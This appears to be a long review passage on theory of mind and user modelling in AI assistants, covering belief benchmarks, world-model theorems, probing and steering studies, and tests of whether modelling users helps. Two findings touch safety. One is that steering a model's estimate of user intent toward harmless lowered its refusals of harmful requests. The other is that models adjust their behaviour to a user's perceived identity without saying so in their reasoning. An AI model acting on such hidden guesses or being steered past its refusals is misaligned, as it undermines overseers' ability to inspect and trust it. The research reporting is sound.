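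The better score for James and Mary suggests another explanation. People rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. Grice's cooperative listener would look for a sensible reason for the question, and might conclude that the user wants to know whether her belief is correct. Under that reading, "yes" is still right when p is true but wrong when p is false, which is roughly the pattern Suzgun and colleagues found. Asking whether James believes something is less odd, because it sounds like a comprehension-test question.

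A habit of checking facts would have the same effect. Suzgun and colleagues also told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which was true but too recent for the model to know. The model failed to confirm that they believed it, apparently because it checked the claim against its own outdated information. The habit was harmful here because the user was better informed than the model.

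Neither explanation accounts for everything. The models still got nearly a fifth of the questions about James's and Mary's false beliefs wrong, and those questions aren't odd in the same way. De Haan and colleagues found a similar confusion between beliefs and facts in some of the newer models. One model judged the statement that Hannah had thought Abi went home sick to be true because Abi had in fact gone home sick. The user's own opinion played no part in that error.

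Researchers could separate the explanations by adding a sentence to the KaBLE question, such as "I'm not asking whether it's true." If the models then nearly always answered yes, they had recorded the belief all along but had been answering a different question. Researchers could also let the models reply freely. A reply like "You do believe that, but it isn't so" shows that a model has understood both the user and the facts, and a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that reply.

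### What a score says about an assistant

A high score on varied and unfamiliar stories is reasonable evidence that a model can work out what somebody believes when asked. Whether models could do this was in doubt in 2023, but for simpler stories the doubt has largely gone. Having this ability makes the first view more practical, since an assistant can't model its users' minds if its underlying model lacks it. But a high score doesn't show that the assistant will model its users' minds without being asked.

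In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to think about other people's minds and then drawing the right conclusions. They argue that story tests cover only the second step, because the questions make it obvious that someone's beliefs matter. To check, they asked models how many layers of belief were involved in each question from FANToM and another benchmark. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, so its wrong answers to the questions themselves probably didn't come from overlooking the need to think about beliefs. An assistant asked to help with a tax return gets no such hint that the user's beliefs matter.

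The stories also contain everything a reader needs to answer, and usually have a single right answer. An assistant may have to judge what a user believes from one sentence, and should often remain unsure. The characters are also strangers, described in only a paragraph. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, report that the psychologist Geoff Bird urged AI researchers to abandon inadequate tests, because he thinks the core of theory of mind is understanding how an individual's traits carry over from one situation to another. Months of remembered conversations might show that a user tends to overestimate legal risks, but these stories can't test whether an assistant would use that information when she asks about her taxes.

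Average scores can hide errors that matter a lot to users. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for help, 100 of them because of a false belief. If the assistant judged users the way o1-preview judged the characters in the reworded stories, it would spot all 100 false beliefs but also treat 576 of the other 900 people as mistaken. With GPT-4o's error rates, it would miss about 61 of the 100 and wrongly treat about 175 of the others as mistaken. The two models' overall scores on those stories, 68 and 59.5 per cent, don't show this difference. Which assistant would be better depends on how much harm an uncorrected mistake does and how much an unnecessary correction annoys people.

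Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. A model can fail because it can't track beliefs, because it reads the question in a different sense, as may have happened with KaBLE, or because it correctly identifies what its partner needs but sends the message too late. A low score on working out what others can see is a serious concern for a household robot but a minor one for a program that edits letters. A model that does poorly on all these tests might still serve most users well by following good rules. The tests also don't measure whether a model would use these skills to help people, since a competent swindler would pass all of them.

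A test closer to an assistant's work would resemble the one Wagner and colleagues recommend, in which a model takes part in an exchange and has to decide for itself whether anyone's beliefs matter. Researchers could send an assistant many requests for a tax adviser. Some would come from people who wrongly think the law requires one, some from people who are legally required to hire one, and some from people who just dislike paperwork, with a clue to the reason in each message. The researchers would check whether the assistant corrected only the first group, without asking it what any user believes.

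## Whether capable assistants form a model of the user anyway

Developers may not get to choose whether an assistant models its users. Training rewards replies that suit the people who rate them, and modeling those people is one way to produce such replies. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, argue that this naturally leads language models to form user models. If every capable assistant does so, the first two views differ less, because an assistant that followed good rules would have a user model too. What that model contained and how it affected the replies would then matter more.

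### The good regulator theorem

Attempts to prove that successful systems must contain models go back at least to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat. The paper claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that it has the same structure. On a generous reading, an assistant that served its users as well as possible would have to model them.

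The proof shows much less than that. Suppose a thermostat measures the temperature outside and adjusts a heater. To keep the room as steady as possible without needless complication, it should always choose the same setting at the same outside temperature. The theorem shows only this kind of consistency, and only under several strong assumptions, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*. The list of settings then counts as the "model", even if the thermostat chooses the same setting at every temperature. By that standard, an assistant that sent the same reply to everyone who asked about tax could count as a model of its users.

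The researcher John Wentworth called the original good regulator paper perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper", according to a comment on *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper because it doesn't clearly state its assumptions or its conclusion, according to a comment on *Fixing the good regulator theorem*. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point to apparent counterexamples in *A “good regulator theorem” for embodied agents*: researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model at all. They think a different theorem can rescue the intuition, though.

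### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. Their agent chooses actions to achieve a given goal and must be competent at a wide range of goals with up to n steps. Competent means that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so if δ (delta) is 0.1, its chance is at least 90 per cent of the best possible. They also assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the current state completely, and that every state can eventually lead to every other.

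Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out a world model from them, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability that an action has a particular result. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate could be off by about 0.25 for an agent that can handle ten-step goals, but by only about 0.07 for one that can handle 100-step goals.

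The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to press a lift button that works 70 per cent of the time. To succeed, it must either switch on a green lamp and then have the button work at most k times in the next 20 presses, or switch on a red lamp and then have the button work more than k times. If k is 13, a good robot chooses red, because the chance of more than 13 successes is 61 per cent. If k is 14, it chooses green, because the chance of at most 14 is 58 per cent. From the switch at 14 out of 20, the researchers can infer that the button works about 70 per cent of the time. They can repeat this for every action and every result without looking inside the robot.

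In practice, the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's way of choosing actions contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent consults such a model when it plans. The term "world model" is also loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. The theorem is therefore compatible with Riemer and colleagues' view that an assistant needs no explicit model.

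Short-sighted agents are also an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the immediate result of its next action without containing any of this information. An assistant whose training rewards each reply separately looks rather like that agent, while one trained to finish long tasks for people looks more like the agent in the main theorem.

### Whether the proof covers users

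The proof does not cover conversations, so extending the theorem to them is an inference. The user would be part of the environment, the assistant's replies would be its actions, and the user's beliefs would be part of the state. A world model would then include, for example, the probability that a user who thinks she must use a tax adviser will change her mind after reading an explanation.

The original proof doesn't cover this case, because an assistant can't see what anybody believes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that get only imperfect information about the state and may choose partly at random, as long as δ is below 0.5.

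However, the new proof covers only agents that are good at bringing about hidden states, such as the user no longer believing that she needs an adviser. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing how the underlying world works. Companies can't observe users' beliefs, and they train assistants largely on things they can observe, such as ratings, so the theorem may not apply to the assistants they build.

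Even where Cifuentes's proof applies, knowing how people in general react is different from knowing what this user thinks. The proof holds even if the agent can't tell which state it is in because every state looks the same. Similarly, an assistant could know how people who are wrong about advisers usually respond to a correction without knowing whether the user is one of them.

The theorem also guarantees little about rare reactions. Suppose one user in 100 misreads a certain warning, so P is 0.01. For an agent with a δ of 0.1 that can handle goals of 100 steps, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent could still treat the misreading as impossible. The guarantee is weakest for unusual users, who matter most on the first view.

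Finally, users may change their behaviour as they get used to an assistant, whereas the theorem assumes fixed rules. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), other agents make the world seem unstable, and simple prediction treats their actions as noise. The paper therefore proposes adding a separate model of the other agents to a learned world model. This addition would be unnecessary if the world model reliably included one.

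The theory thus gives some reason to expect that capable assistants know how people tend to react, but it can't show whether they keep track of individual users. One way to find out is to have a model write the user's next message, as *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes. Most researchers have looked at models' internal activity instead.

### Reading a user's traits from a model's activity

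As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 4,096 in a small model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict, for example, whether the user is a man or a woman. Researchers choose the weights using conversations for which they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones.

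In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activity. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, though Nguyen reports an average accuracy of 80 per cent on conversations with real people. Chen's team used a second set of probes to alter the chatbot's estimates.

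These figures are weaker evidence of a user model than they look. Language models, including Llama-2-Chat itself, wrote most of the evidence into the conversations when they played users with a given trait. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier whose only input was which words and short strings of letters occurred in those conversations. It was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, about as often as the probes. For age, both scored 98 per cent, which leaves almost no room for a probe to show that the chatbot had worked anything out. Viegas (2024), who helped to write the dashboard paper, had raised the same doubt in a talk, with the example of a user who types "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe predicts that this user is wealthy, but it might be detecting the word "Rolls-Royce" rather than the chatbot's estimate of the user.

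Garg says that this doesn't rule out a user model. Other claims based on probes passed the same check. Probes trained on number comparisons to detect whether a statement is true were right 97 per cent of the time about Spanish–English translations. The classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance, because the vocabulary it had learned from one subject was useless for the other.

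Choi and colleagues used real conversations instead of role-play. Because a chatbot may be wrong about a user, they compared their readings with its "revealed belief", which they inferred from its answers to follow-up requests. If a user asks where to renew her driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that she lives in Japan. To read the chatbot's activity, they trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about it. The decoder matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time and the gender revealed by the chatbot's answers 73 per cent of the time. Asking the chatbot to guess the user's gender gave the right answer 56 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence of a user model than the 2024 scores, although the numbers are lower. They come from one small model and cover only gender, because Choi and colleagues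 couldn't find suitable follow-up requests for the other traits.

Similar information turns up in larger models. In research from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, models trained to describe the internal activity of several versions of Claude in ordinary language mentioned user traits such as gender.

### Whether the information changes replies

A model may contain information about a user that has no effect on its answers. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means changing the model's internal activity to see whether its output changes. For example, they can average the activity over many conversations with women and over many with men, then add the difference while the model answers a user. A method that can read a trait may still fail to steer the model. Choi and colleagues' decoder could often read a trait from a single middle layer, but could steer the model reliably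 only when it used every layer.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, designed a method for doing both. They let a model read a conversation, compressed the 4,096 numbers from one layer to 128, and inserted those into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the compression and the insertion until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user as the first did, so the 128 numbers had to contain what the model had inferred about the user.

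In Llama-3.1-8B, edits through these 128 numbers switched the model's answer about the user 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for edits based on the full activity and 13 per cent for random changes of the same size. The edits through the 128 numbers weren't very precise, since they also switched 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes. Beyond questionnaires, changing the inferred user in Holmov and colleagues' examples also changed which film the model recommended and who the main character of a story was.

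In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the user's identity by giving models the names and email addresses of different people, then set tasks to which that identity wasn't directly relevant. In one task, models chose an action in an ethical dilemma and rated their confidence that they would go through with it. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was 5 percentage points lower when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, than with ordinary users. In a wider test, 22 of 24 models were less confident with her. Most of the effects were small, but they show that some current models adjust to who is asking even when nobody wants them to.

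The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3 per cent of their written reasoning, while the older GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent. Holmov and colleagues warn that stopping a model from stating its view of a user may not stop that view from affecting its replies, and may make the view harder to inspect. This complicates the second view, because a company can tell its assistant to follow the norms of a role and treat everyone alike, and the assistant may still respond to its guesses about the user.

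### Beliefs and wants instead of traits

Most of these findings concern who the user is. An assistant could estimate a user's age and income accurately without detecting that she thinks she has to use a tax adviser.

There is some evidence that models represent beliefs, but much of it is about characters in stories. In 2024 work covered by Nguyen's survey, Zhu, Zhang and Wang used probes to read what characters believed, as distinct from what was true. Steering the model with those probes significantly changed its performance on false-belief questions. Bortoletto and colleagues, also covered by the survey, found that probes were more accurate on larger models, although even a very small model accurately represented the beliefs of an all-knowing observer. Those beliefs match the facts, so they are easier to represent than a false belief like Sally's.

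Training on text encourages models to learn to track what people believe and want. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to consider what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. Users' messages are also written by people with beliefs and wants, so the same ability could carry over to users. But a user's false beliefs may be harder to detect than a character's, because the user can't point them out as a narrator often does.

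The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied come closer to describing users' minds. They include whether the user is stressed or sad, whether she wants the truth or just confirmation, and whether she means harm. When the researchers changed the model's estimate of the user's intent from hostile to harmless, it refused fewer harmful requests, although the requests stayed the same. Changing its estimate of the user's gender had no more effect than a random change. The researchers could read the estimate of intent, which affected the model's replies and seemed to concern what the user wanted.

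They may not have edited an estimate of intent, though. The edits for hostile intent, distrust of AI, low tolerance for errors and a hostile manner all changed the model's activity in nearly the same way, so the model may track only whether a conversation is generally unfriendly or dangerous. Making a conversation seem safer could also make the request seem safer, and the control for gender doesn't rule that out.

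Holmov and colleagues also estimate that only about 20 per cent of the user model was specific to the individual. The rest described the same default user for everybody, who was male, European, middle-income and well-meaning, though the models were highly confident only that the user was well-meaning. The researchers chose the list of attributes themselves and studied three small models, so larger models may well form more detailed pictures of people.

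"Wants the truth" is still much less specific than "thinks an adviser is compulsory". To look for a belief as specific as the second, researchers could borrow Garg's check and train a probe to detect mistaken users in conversations about visas and medicines, then test it on conversations about tax, where a classifier that relied only on visa vocabulary would be little help. If the probe still picked out the users who were wrong about advisers, and reversing its reading made the assistant stop correcting them, the assistant would have formed the kind of user model that the first view requires.

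## Whether modelling users makes assistants more helpful

An assistant may have a detailed model of a user and still help her no better than it would without one. Researchers have tested this by changing how much a language model considers its users. They have trained models on stories about false beliefs, told them to think about the user before replying, trained them to predict the user's next message, or given them notes on how the user had worked before. The gains ranged from nothing to more than 40 percentage points, largely because the tasks differed so much.

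### Better scores on stories

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques that other researchers had developed to raise theory-of-mind scores. They applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and three to GPT-4o, because they couldn't train GPT-4o with the fourth.

Two of the techniques are prompts. The first has the model infer the user's underlying goal and anticipate her follow-up questions. The second has it work out what she already knows, what she wants to achieve and what she may have misunderstood, and then fit its answer to her. The other two train the model on stories like Sally's, which Gong and colleagues rewrote in the first person. One uses supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model correct answers to imitate, and the other uses reinforcement learning.

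The researchers then had the models work with simulated users on maths, physics and moral questions, coding and document editing. No technique produced a statistically significant gain on any of these tasks. GPT-4o answered 83.2 per cent of the questions correctly alone and between 82.6 and 83.4 per cent with the techniques. Llama scored 71.4 per cent alone and slightly less with every technique. Supervised fine-tuning significantly reduced its physics score, from 74.8 to 68.2 per cent.

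The results for counselling were better, at least for GPT-4o. On 300 conversations about mental health, each of the two prompts raised its average score from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant rise of about 3 per cent. On the same conversations, both kinds of training lowered Llama's ethics score, from 5.85 to 5.58 with supervised fine-tuning and to 5.50 with reinforcement learning.

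Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to each pick a problem that mattered to them, such as academic pressure, and discuss it for three rounds. In each round, participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of one model. Random rankings would have given each of the four GPT-4o versions an average rank of 2.5, and the actual averages ranged from 2.43 to 2.56. If people had no preference, differences at least this large would occur by chance 52 per cent of the time. For Llama, the figure was 94 per cent.

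The prompts did change what the models wrote. When a user said only "I took photos at an art gallery", the ordinary model invited her to ask questions, whereas the prompted versions guessed at what she might want to know. People apparently didn't find changes like this consistently better.

One partial explanation is that the techniques sometimes barely improved the models' theory of mind. On one set of stories, GPT-4o's score rose from 49 to at most 52 per cent. But reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on a first-person version of a test called ToMi from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent, and Llama still got no better at the practical tasks.

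A large gain on such stories may have little to do with understanding users. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) built a program that records what each character has seen or heard and updates the character's beliefs only when something new reaches them. A language model translates the story for the program and checks its reasoning. With the program, models averaged up to 95.94 per cent on five story tests, and GPT-5.4 rose from 72.6 to 95.6 per cent. Qian and colleagues then removed the language model, leaving only fixed rules that they had refined on the test questions without seeing the answers. The rules got every question right on ToMi, one of the five tests, but scored only 6.75 per cent on another. Such rules can't help a user with an everyday task, so a perfect ToMi score doesn't show that a system can. Qian and colleagues suspect that some tests overestimate models' theory of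 mind, and they did not measure whether their program helps real users.

Gong and colleagues think that counselling benefits from attention to feelings, whereas practical tasks depend on following what the user knows and is trying to do. Their practical tasks also left little about the user to work out, since a maths problem has the same answer whoever asks it. The tests were fairly small as well. With 100 coding tasks, if about half of a model's programs worked, a technique would have had to raise that share by roughly 14 percentage points for the gain to be statistically significant.

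### Requests that rest on a mistake

Perspective-taking should matter more when a request doesn't fully express what the user wants. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this in a simple grid world where a simulated person has to reach a gem. In one scenario she walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem she seems to want lies behind the red door and then a yellow one, so a good helper brings both keys. Given a few worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants. The person in these scenarios made incomplete requests, but she wasn't mistaken about her situation.

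Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote cases for *BASIS* in which a user's belief doesn't match reality. In their opening example, a Python programmer gets an error because the computer can't find a module, a piece of ready-made code. He concludes that the package containing it is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already on his computer, but Python can keep separate collections of packages, called environments, and his program is running in the wrong one. If the assistant just reinstalls the package, the error will come back. If it considers why he asked, it can check which environment is active and switch to the one that has the package.

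The example supports the first view less clearly than it seems to. An experienced engineer might check the environment whenever this error appeared, without wondering what anyone believed. Knowledge of Python is enough to fix the program. The user's belief matters more to the explanation, because if the assistant switches environments without telling him, he may ask for the same useless reinstallation next week.

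To find out how common such requests are, Ruan and colleagues had software experts read 100 real coding sessions between people and AI agents. In 47 of them, the user's opening instruction was flawed. Users left out something necessary in 24 sessions, asked for something wrong in 14, and did both in nine. The experts traced 42 of the 47 flaws to the user's limited view of the project or to the user's preferences and assumptions. Following the instruction literally would not have completed the task in any of the 47.

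The agents noticed the problem and acted on it in only nine of those sessions, or 19.1 per cent. In 22 they followed the instruction. In the other 16 they asked a question that accepted the user's mistaken framing, as an assistant would if it asked the Python programmer which version of the package to install. This is a weakness of relying on questions instead of modelling the user.

The 47 per cent figure probably overstates how often users give flawed instructions. The researchers sampled only sessions with more than eight turns, and a session that starts badly is likely to run longer. Only 23 of the 100 instructions were requests for something wrong, like the Python programmer's.

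The benchmark has 390 cases about coding, teaching, cultural knowledge and people's preferences. A language model wrote the users' beliefs and requests, based on existing datasets. In one case, a Western cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, thinking the paste is a soup base. A weaker model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it mix. GPT-5 explained that the paste is for a dipping sauce.

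Ruan and colleagues scored each solution by the share of items it satisfied on a checklist written for that case. They compared two ways of asking for it. In one, they asked the model to help without mentioning the user's mental state. In the other, they told it to infer the user's belief and background, then use them in its solution. The averages across the four subjects were:

| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the user's belief and background | Gain |
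|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.32 | 47.55 | 5.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.55 | 37.94 | 5.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.41 | 37.45 | 13.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.60 | 31.21 | 11.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.81 | 15.72 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.47 | 11.21 | 5.73 |

Scores rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 5 on preferences, which fell from 31.87 to 27.49, and Qwen3.5-9B on coding, which fell from 9.41 to 9.25. More reasoning time doesn't account for the gains. Ordinary instructions to reason step by step brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 25.97 and Qwen3.8-27B only to 20.70.

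Gemini did better without the instruction than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. Gemini may already have been taking account of the user's belief, or it may have had more knowledge of the subjects. In either case, the instruction would have less to add. Solutions sometimes improved even when inferences about the user did not. On cultural questions, Gemini's solution score rose from 55.11 to 61.38, while its score for identifying the user's belief fell slightly, from 72.74 to 71.16. The instruction may therefore have helped mainly by getting models to use inferences they could already make. The difference between making such inferences and using them is the difference between literal and functional theory of mind.

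### Whether the belief gives away the answer

The gains may arise because telling a model to work out what the user believes directs its attention to the user's mistake, since the user's belief in BASIS is always false. Ruan and colleagues also had the checklists written so that a model must explicitly refute any misconception, and a model that has just put the misconception into words is more likely to refute it. The benchmark has no users whose beliefs are true, so it can't penalize a model that becomes too quick to correct people.

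Another of their experiments tested whether the content of the belief matters. They gave models the belief and background written for the user in each case, or only one of the two. As a control, they gave models a belief and background taken from other cases. The matching information generally improved solutions, while the information from other cases lowered every model's average score. So the improvement didn't come from the extra text or from a general reminder that users have minds.

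But shuffled beliefs are also misleading clues about the problem. A model fixing a database connection will hardly benefit from being told that the user thinks sesame paste is a soup base. The experiment shows that relevant information helps and irrelevant information hurts, but not that the relevant information has to be about the user's mind. To test this, the researchers could have told the model that "the package may not be missing", without mentioning the user, and compared the results.

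How much it helps a model to know what a user believes seems to depend on the subject. Ruan and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, descriptions of users' beliefs. Several models had written the descriptions, and a scoring model had picked the most accurate ones. They raised Qwen3-8B's solution score from 7.46 to 19.90 on cultural cases with no earlier conversation, but on coding cases the score fell from 8.37 to 7.27. A model told that a cook thinks sesame paste is a soup base needs only to know what sesame paste is for, whereas one told that a programmer blames a missing package still has to find the real cause of the error.

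A coding case from the same paper shows how a model can identify a user's mistaken belief and then adopt it. A developer's database tool rejects a connection because it requires a security certificate. He thinks the tool is misreading the certificate file's location and asks for the location to be rewritten, but the program never passes the certificate settings to the tool. The ordinary Qwen3-8B described his belief accurately, accepted it as the diagnosis and recommended the useless change. After Ruan and colleagues trained the model, it described the same belief but found the real cause.

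The researchers rewarded the model during training for good solutions and for accurate descriptions of users' beliefs and backgrounds. This training raised its solution scores by about 9.5 points on average when it had ten turns of conversation to read. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on solutions alone, so the gain could have come mostly from practice at solving such problems.

Reading the ten turns helped even more, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score from 37.45 to 68.44. The turns show the user trying one thing after another based on the mistaken belief, which makes the belief easier to infer. They also show each attempt failing, which is evidence about the problem itself. Similarly, a doctor who hears that a patient's antacids haven't worked learns what the patient thought was wrong and that it may be something else.

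Tasks in which AI agents cooperate provide somewhat cleaner evidence, because success doesn't depend on refuting anyone. Ruan and colleagues tested agents on 65 group decisions in which each agent held only part of the information, and told them to consider what the others might know, lack or believe. With this instruction, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 67.44 to 75.26 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 71.48 to 79.17. The instruction also included general advice, such as separating observations from interpretations, and that advice could have helped by itself.

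### Predicting the user's reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to anticipate how a user would react to a draft. Their method, CToM, lets the assistant ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. Before showing the user a draft, the assistant predicts the user's reply, and a simple program classes that reply as satisfied or unsatisfied by looking for telltale phrases. If the predicted reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. In one example, the assistant predicts that a user will find the section on Ultron, a comic-book villain, too weak, and improves it before she sees the draft.

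To train the predictions, Zeng and colleagues used a second language model as the user. It replied to the drafts it saw, and afterwards the researchers asked it how it would have replied to those the assistant had discarded. They then adjusted the assistant to reduce

Loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(wordᵢ)

Here n is the number of words (strictly, word pieces) in the simulated user's reply, and P(wordᵢ) is the probability the assistant assigned to each one, given the conversation, the draft and the words before it. The loss would be 0.69 if the assistant assigned every word a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it assigned every word 0.9. The researchers combined this loss with reinforcement learning that rewarded good final results and slightly penalized taking up the user's time.

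Qwen3-8B solved 69.1 per cent of a set of hard maths problems before training. Its score rose to 74.1 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning, to 77.8 per cent with the drafting and revising procedure but no training in predicting the user, and to 79.6 per cent with the full method. About two-thirds of the full method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore came without that training.

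The last 1.8 points are about as large as the statistical uncertainty in each score. The other comparisons strengthen the case for prediction training. Without the penalty on users' time, prediction training raised the maths score from 77.2 to 82.2 per cent, and it also helped in all four comparisons on coding and writing. It reduced the number of replies users had to send by 8 per cent on coding tasks and 17 per cent on writing.

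Zeng and colleagues also found that encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores on maths, coding and writing. Without this encouragement, the trained assistant almost never asked questions in maths or coding, but questions made up about a third of its actions in writing, where users had left much more unsaid. The researchers encouraged questions by rewarding the assistant for varying its choice of action, which doesn't favour good questions over pointless ones. The result is therefore evidence against asking for its own sake, but only weak evidence about well-chosen questions.

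CToM predicts what the user will say, so it models her behaviour. It may encode something about her beliefs to make that prediction, but its output never describes them.

A user's likely reply is an imperfect guide to what she needs. In the missing-package example, the assistant might predict that the programmer will reply, "It still doesn't work," and look for another cause. But a user who asks it to delete a backup, not knowing it is her only complete one, will probably say thank you. Predicting the reply works best on mistakes that show up before the user replies, and is weakest when she is content because she doesn't know what is wrong.

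The simulated users also knew things that real users wouldn't. In the maths tasks, the simulated user had the reference answer, and the conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct solution. An assistant that learned to predict this user's complaints was partly learning to predict when its own answer was wrong. That skill is valuable, but it is closer to checking one's work than to understanding a person who needs help because she can't solve the problem.

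### Remembering how a user works

The largest gain came from giving a coding agent a memory of its user. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired the coding agent with a second agent that keeps records of past sessions, notes on each one and a profile of the user's habits and preferences. The coding agent can consult this second agent when an instruction is unclear. If a user asks for a program that collects data from websites, for example, the profile may show which software library she prefers.

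For their main test, the researchers replaced the detailed descriptions of 500 real software problems with vague requests. A language model played the users, following 15 profiles based on real developers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the pair solved 59.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 18.1 per cent for the coding agent alone.

In that comparison, the pair had far more information than the agent working alone, so Zhou and colleagues also let a single agent search the old sessions. It did worse than the pair with every model they tested, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching lowered the success rate from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. In a smaller trial on 100 problems, one agent that handled both the coding and the user modelling solved 27 per cent. So the past sessions helped much more when a separate agent had summarized them, partly because dividing the work spared the coding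 agent from reading a long history.

The researchers judged success by whether the program passed its tests. Knowing a user's habits may have helped so much with this because of how the agents got their information. The simulated users had the full problem descriptions but differed in how willing they were to share them. Some would answer only one question and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many at once. An agent that knew this could save its question for what mattered most. If that explains the gain, the agent benefited from knowing how to talk to the user and didn't need to detect any false beliefs.

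Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74.1 per cent of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1 per cent with changes. Many suggestions repeated standing preferences, such as keeping edits small, which the developers evidently recognized as their own. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the developers got more done, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it does.

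### What real users leave out

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2024 experiment with 68 people, found that giving an AI teammate theory-of-mind abilities did not significantly change the team's performance. People tended to believe that the agent understood them when it coordinated its actions with theirs. This suggests that people can feel understood by an AI without getting better results. GPT-4o's counselling may have done the reverse, giving people better results without making them feel understood.

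The strongest evidence about real users comes from a study that didn't vary user modelling. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care they should seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

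When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5 per cent and below 44.2 per cent respectively. These people were no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

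Users often gave the models incomplete information and often didn't use what the models told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and users were not very good at telling which.

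An assistant that was better at perspective-taking might have realized that a frightened person with a headache may not know that a stiff neck matters, or noticed that she hadn't grasped which of its suggestions was urgent. However, a nurse on a telephone helpline can ask about a stiff neck just because it is on her list. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. The study shows that medical knowledge is not enough to help people, but not whether the remedy is a model of the individual patient or a good set of questions.

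### Why the results differ

Tests with simulated users probably overstate how well some of these methods work. Bean and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4o playing the patients, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. Worse, they did well on different scenarios than people did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may know too much and comply too readily. In CToM, the assistant and the simulated user were both Qwen models, which may have made the user's replies easier for the assistant to predict. Zeng and colleagues call a study with real people the most important next step.

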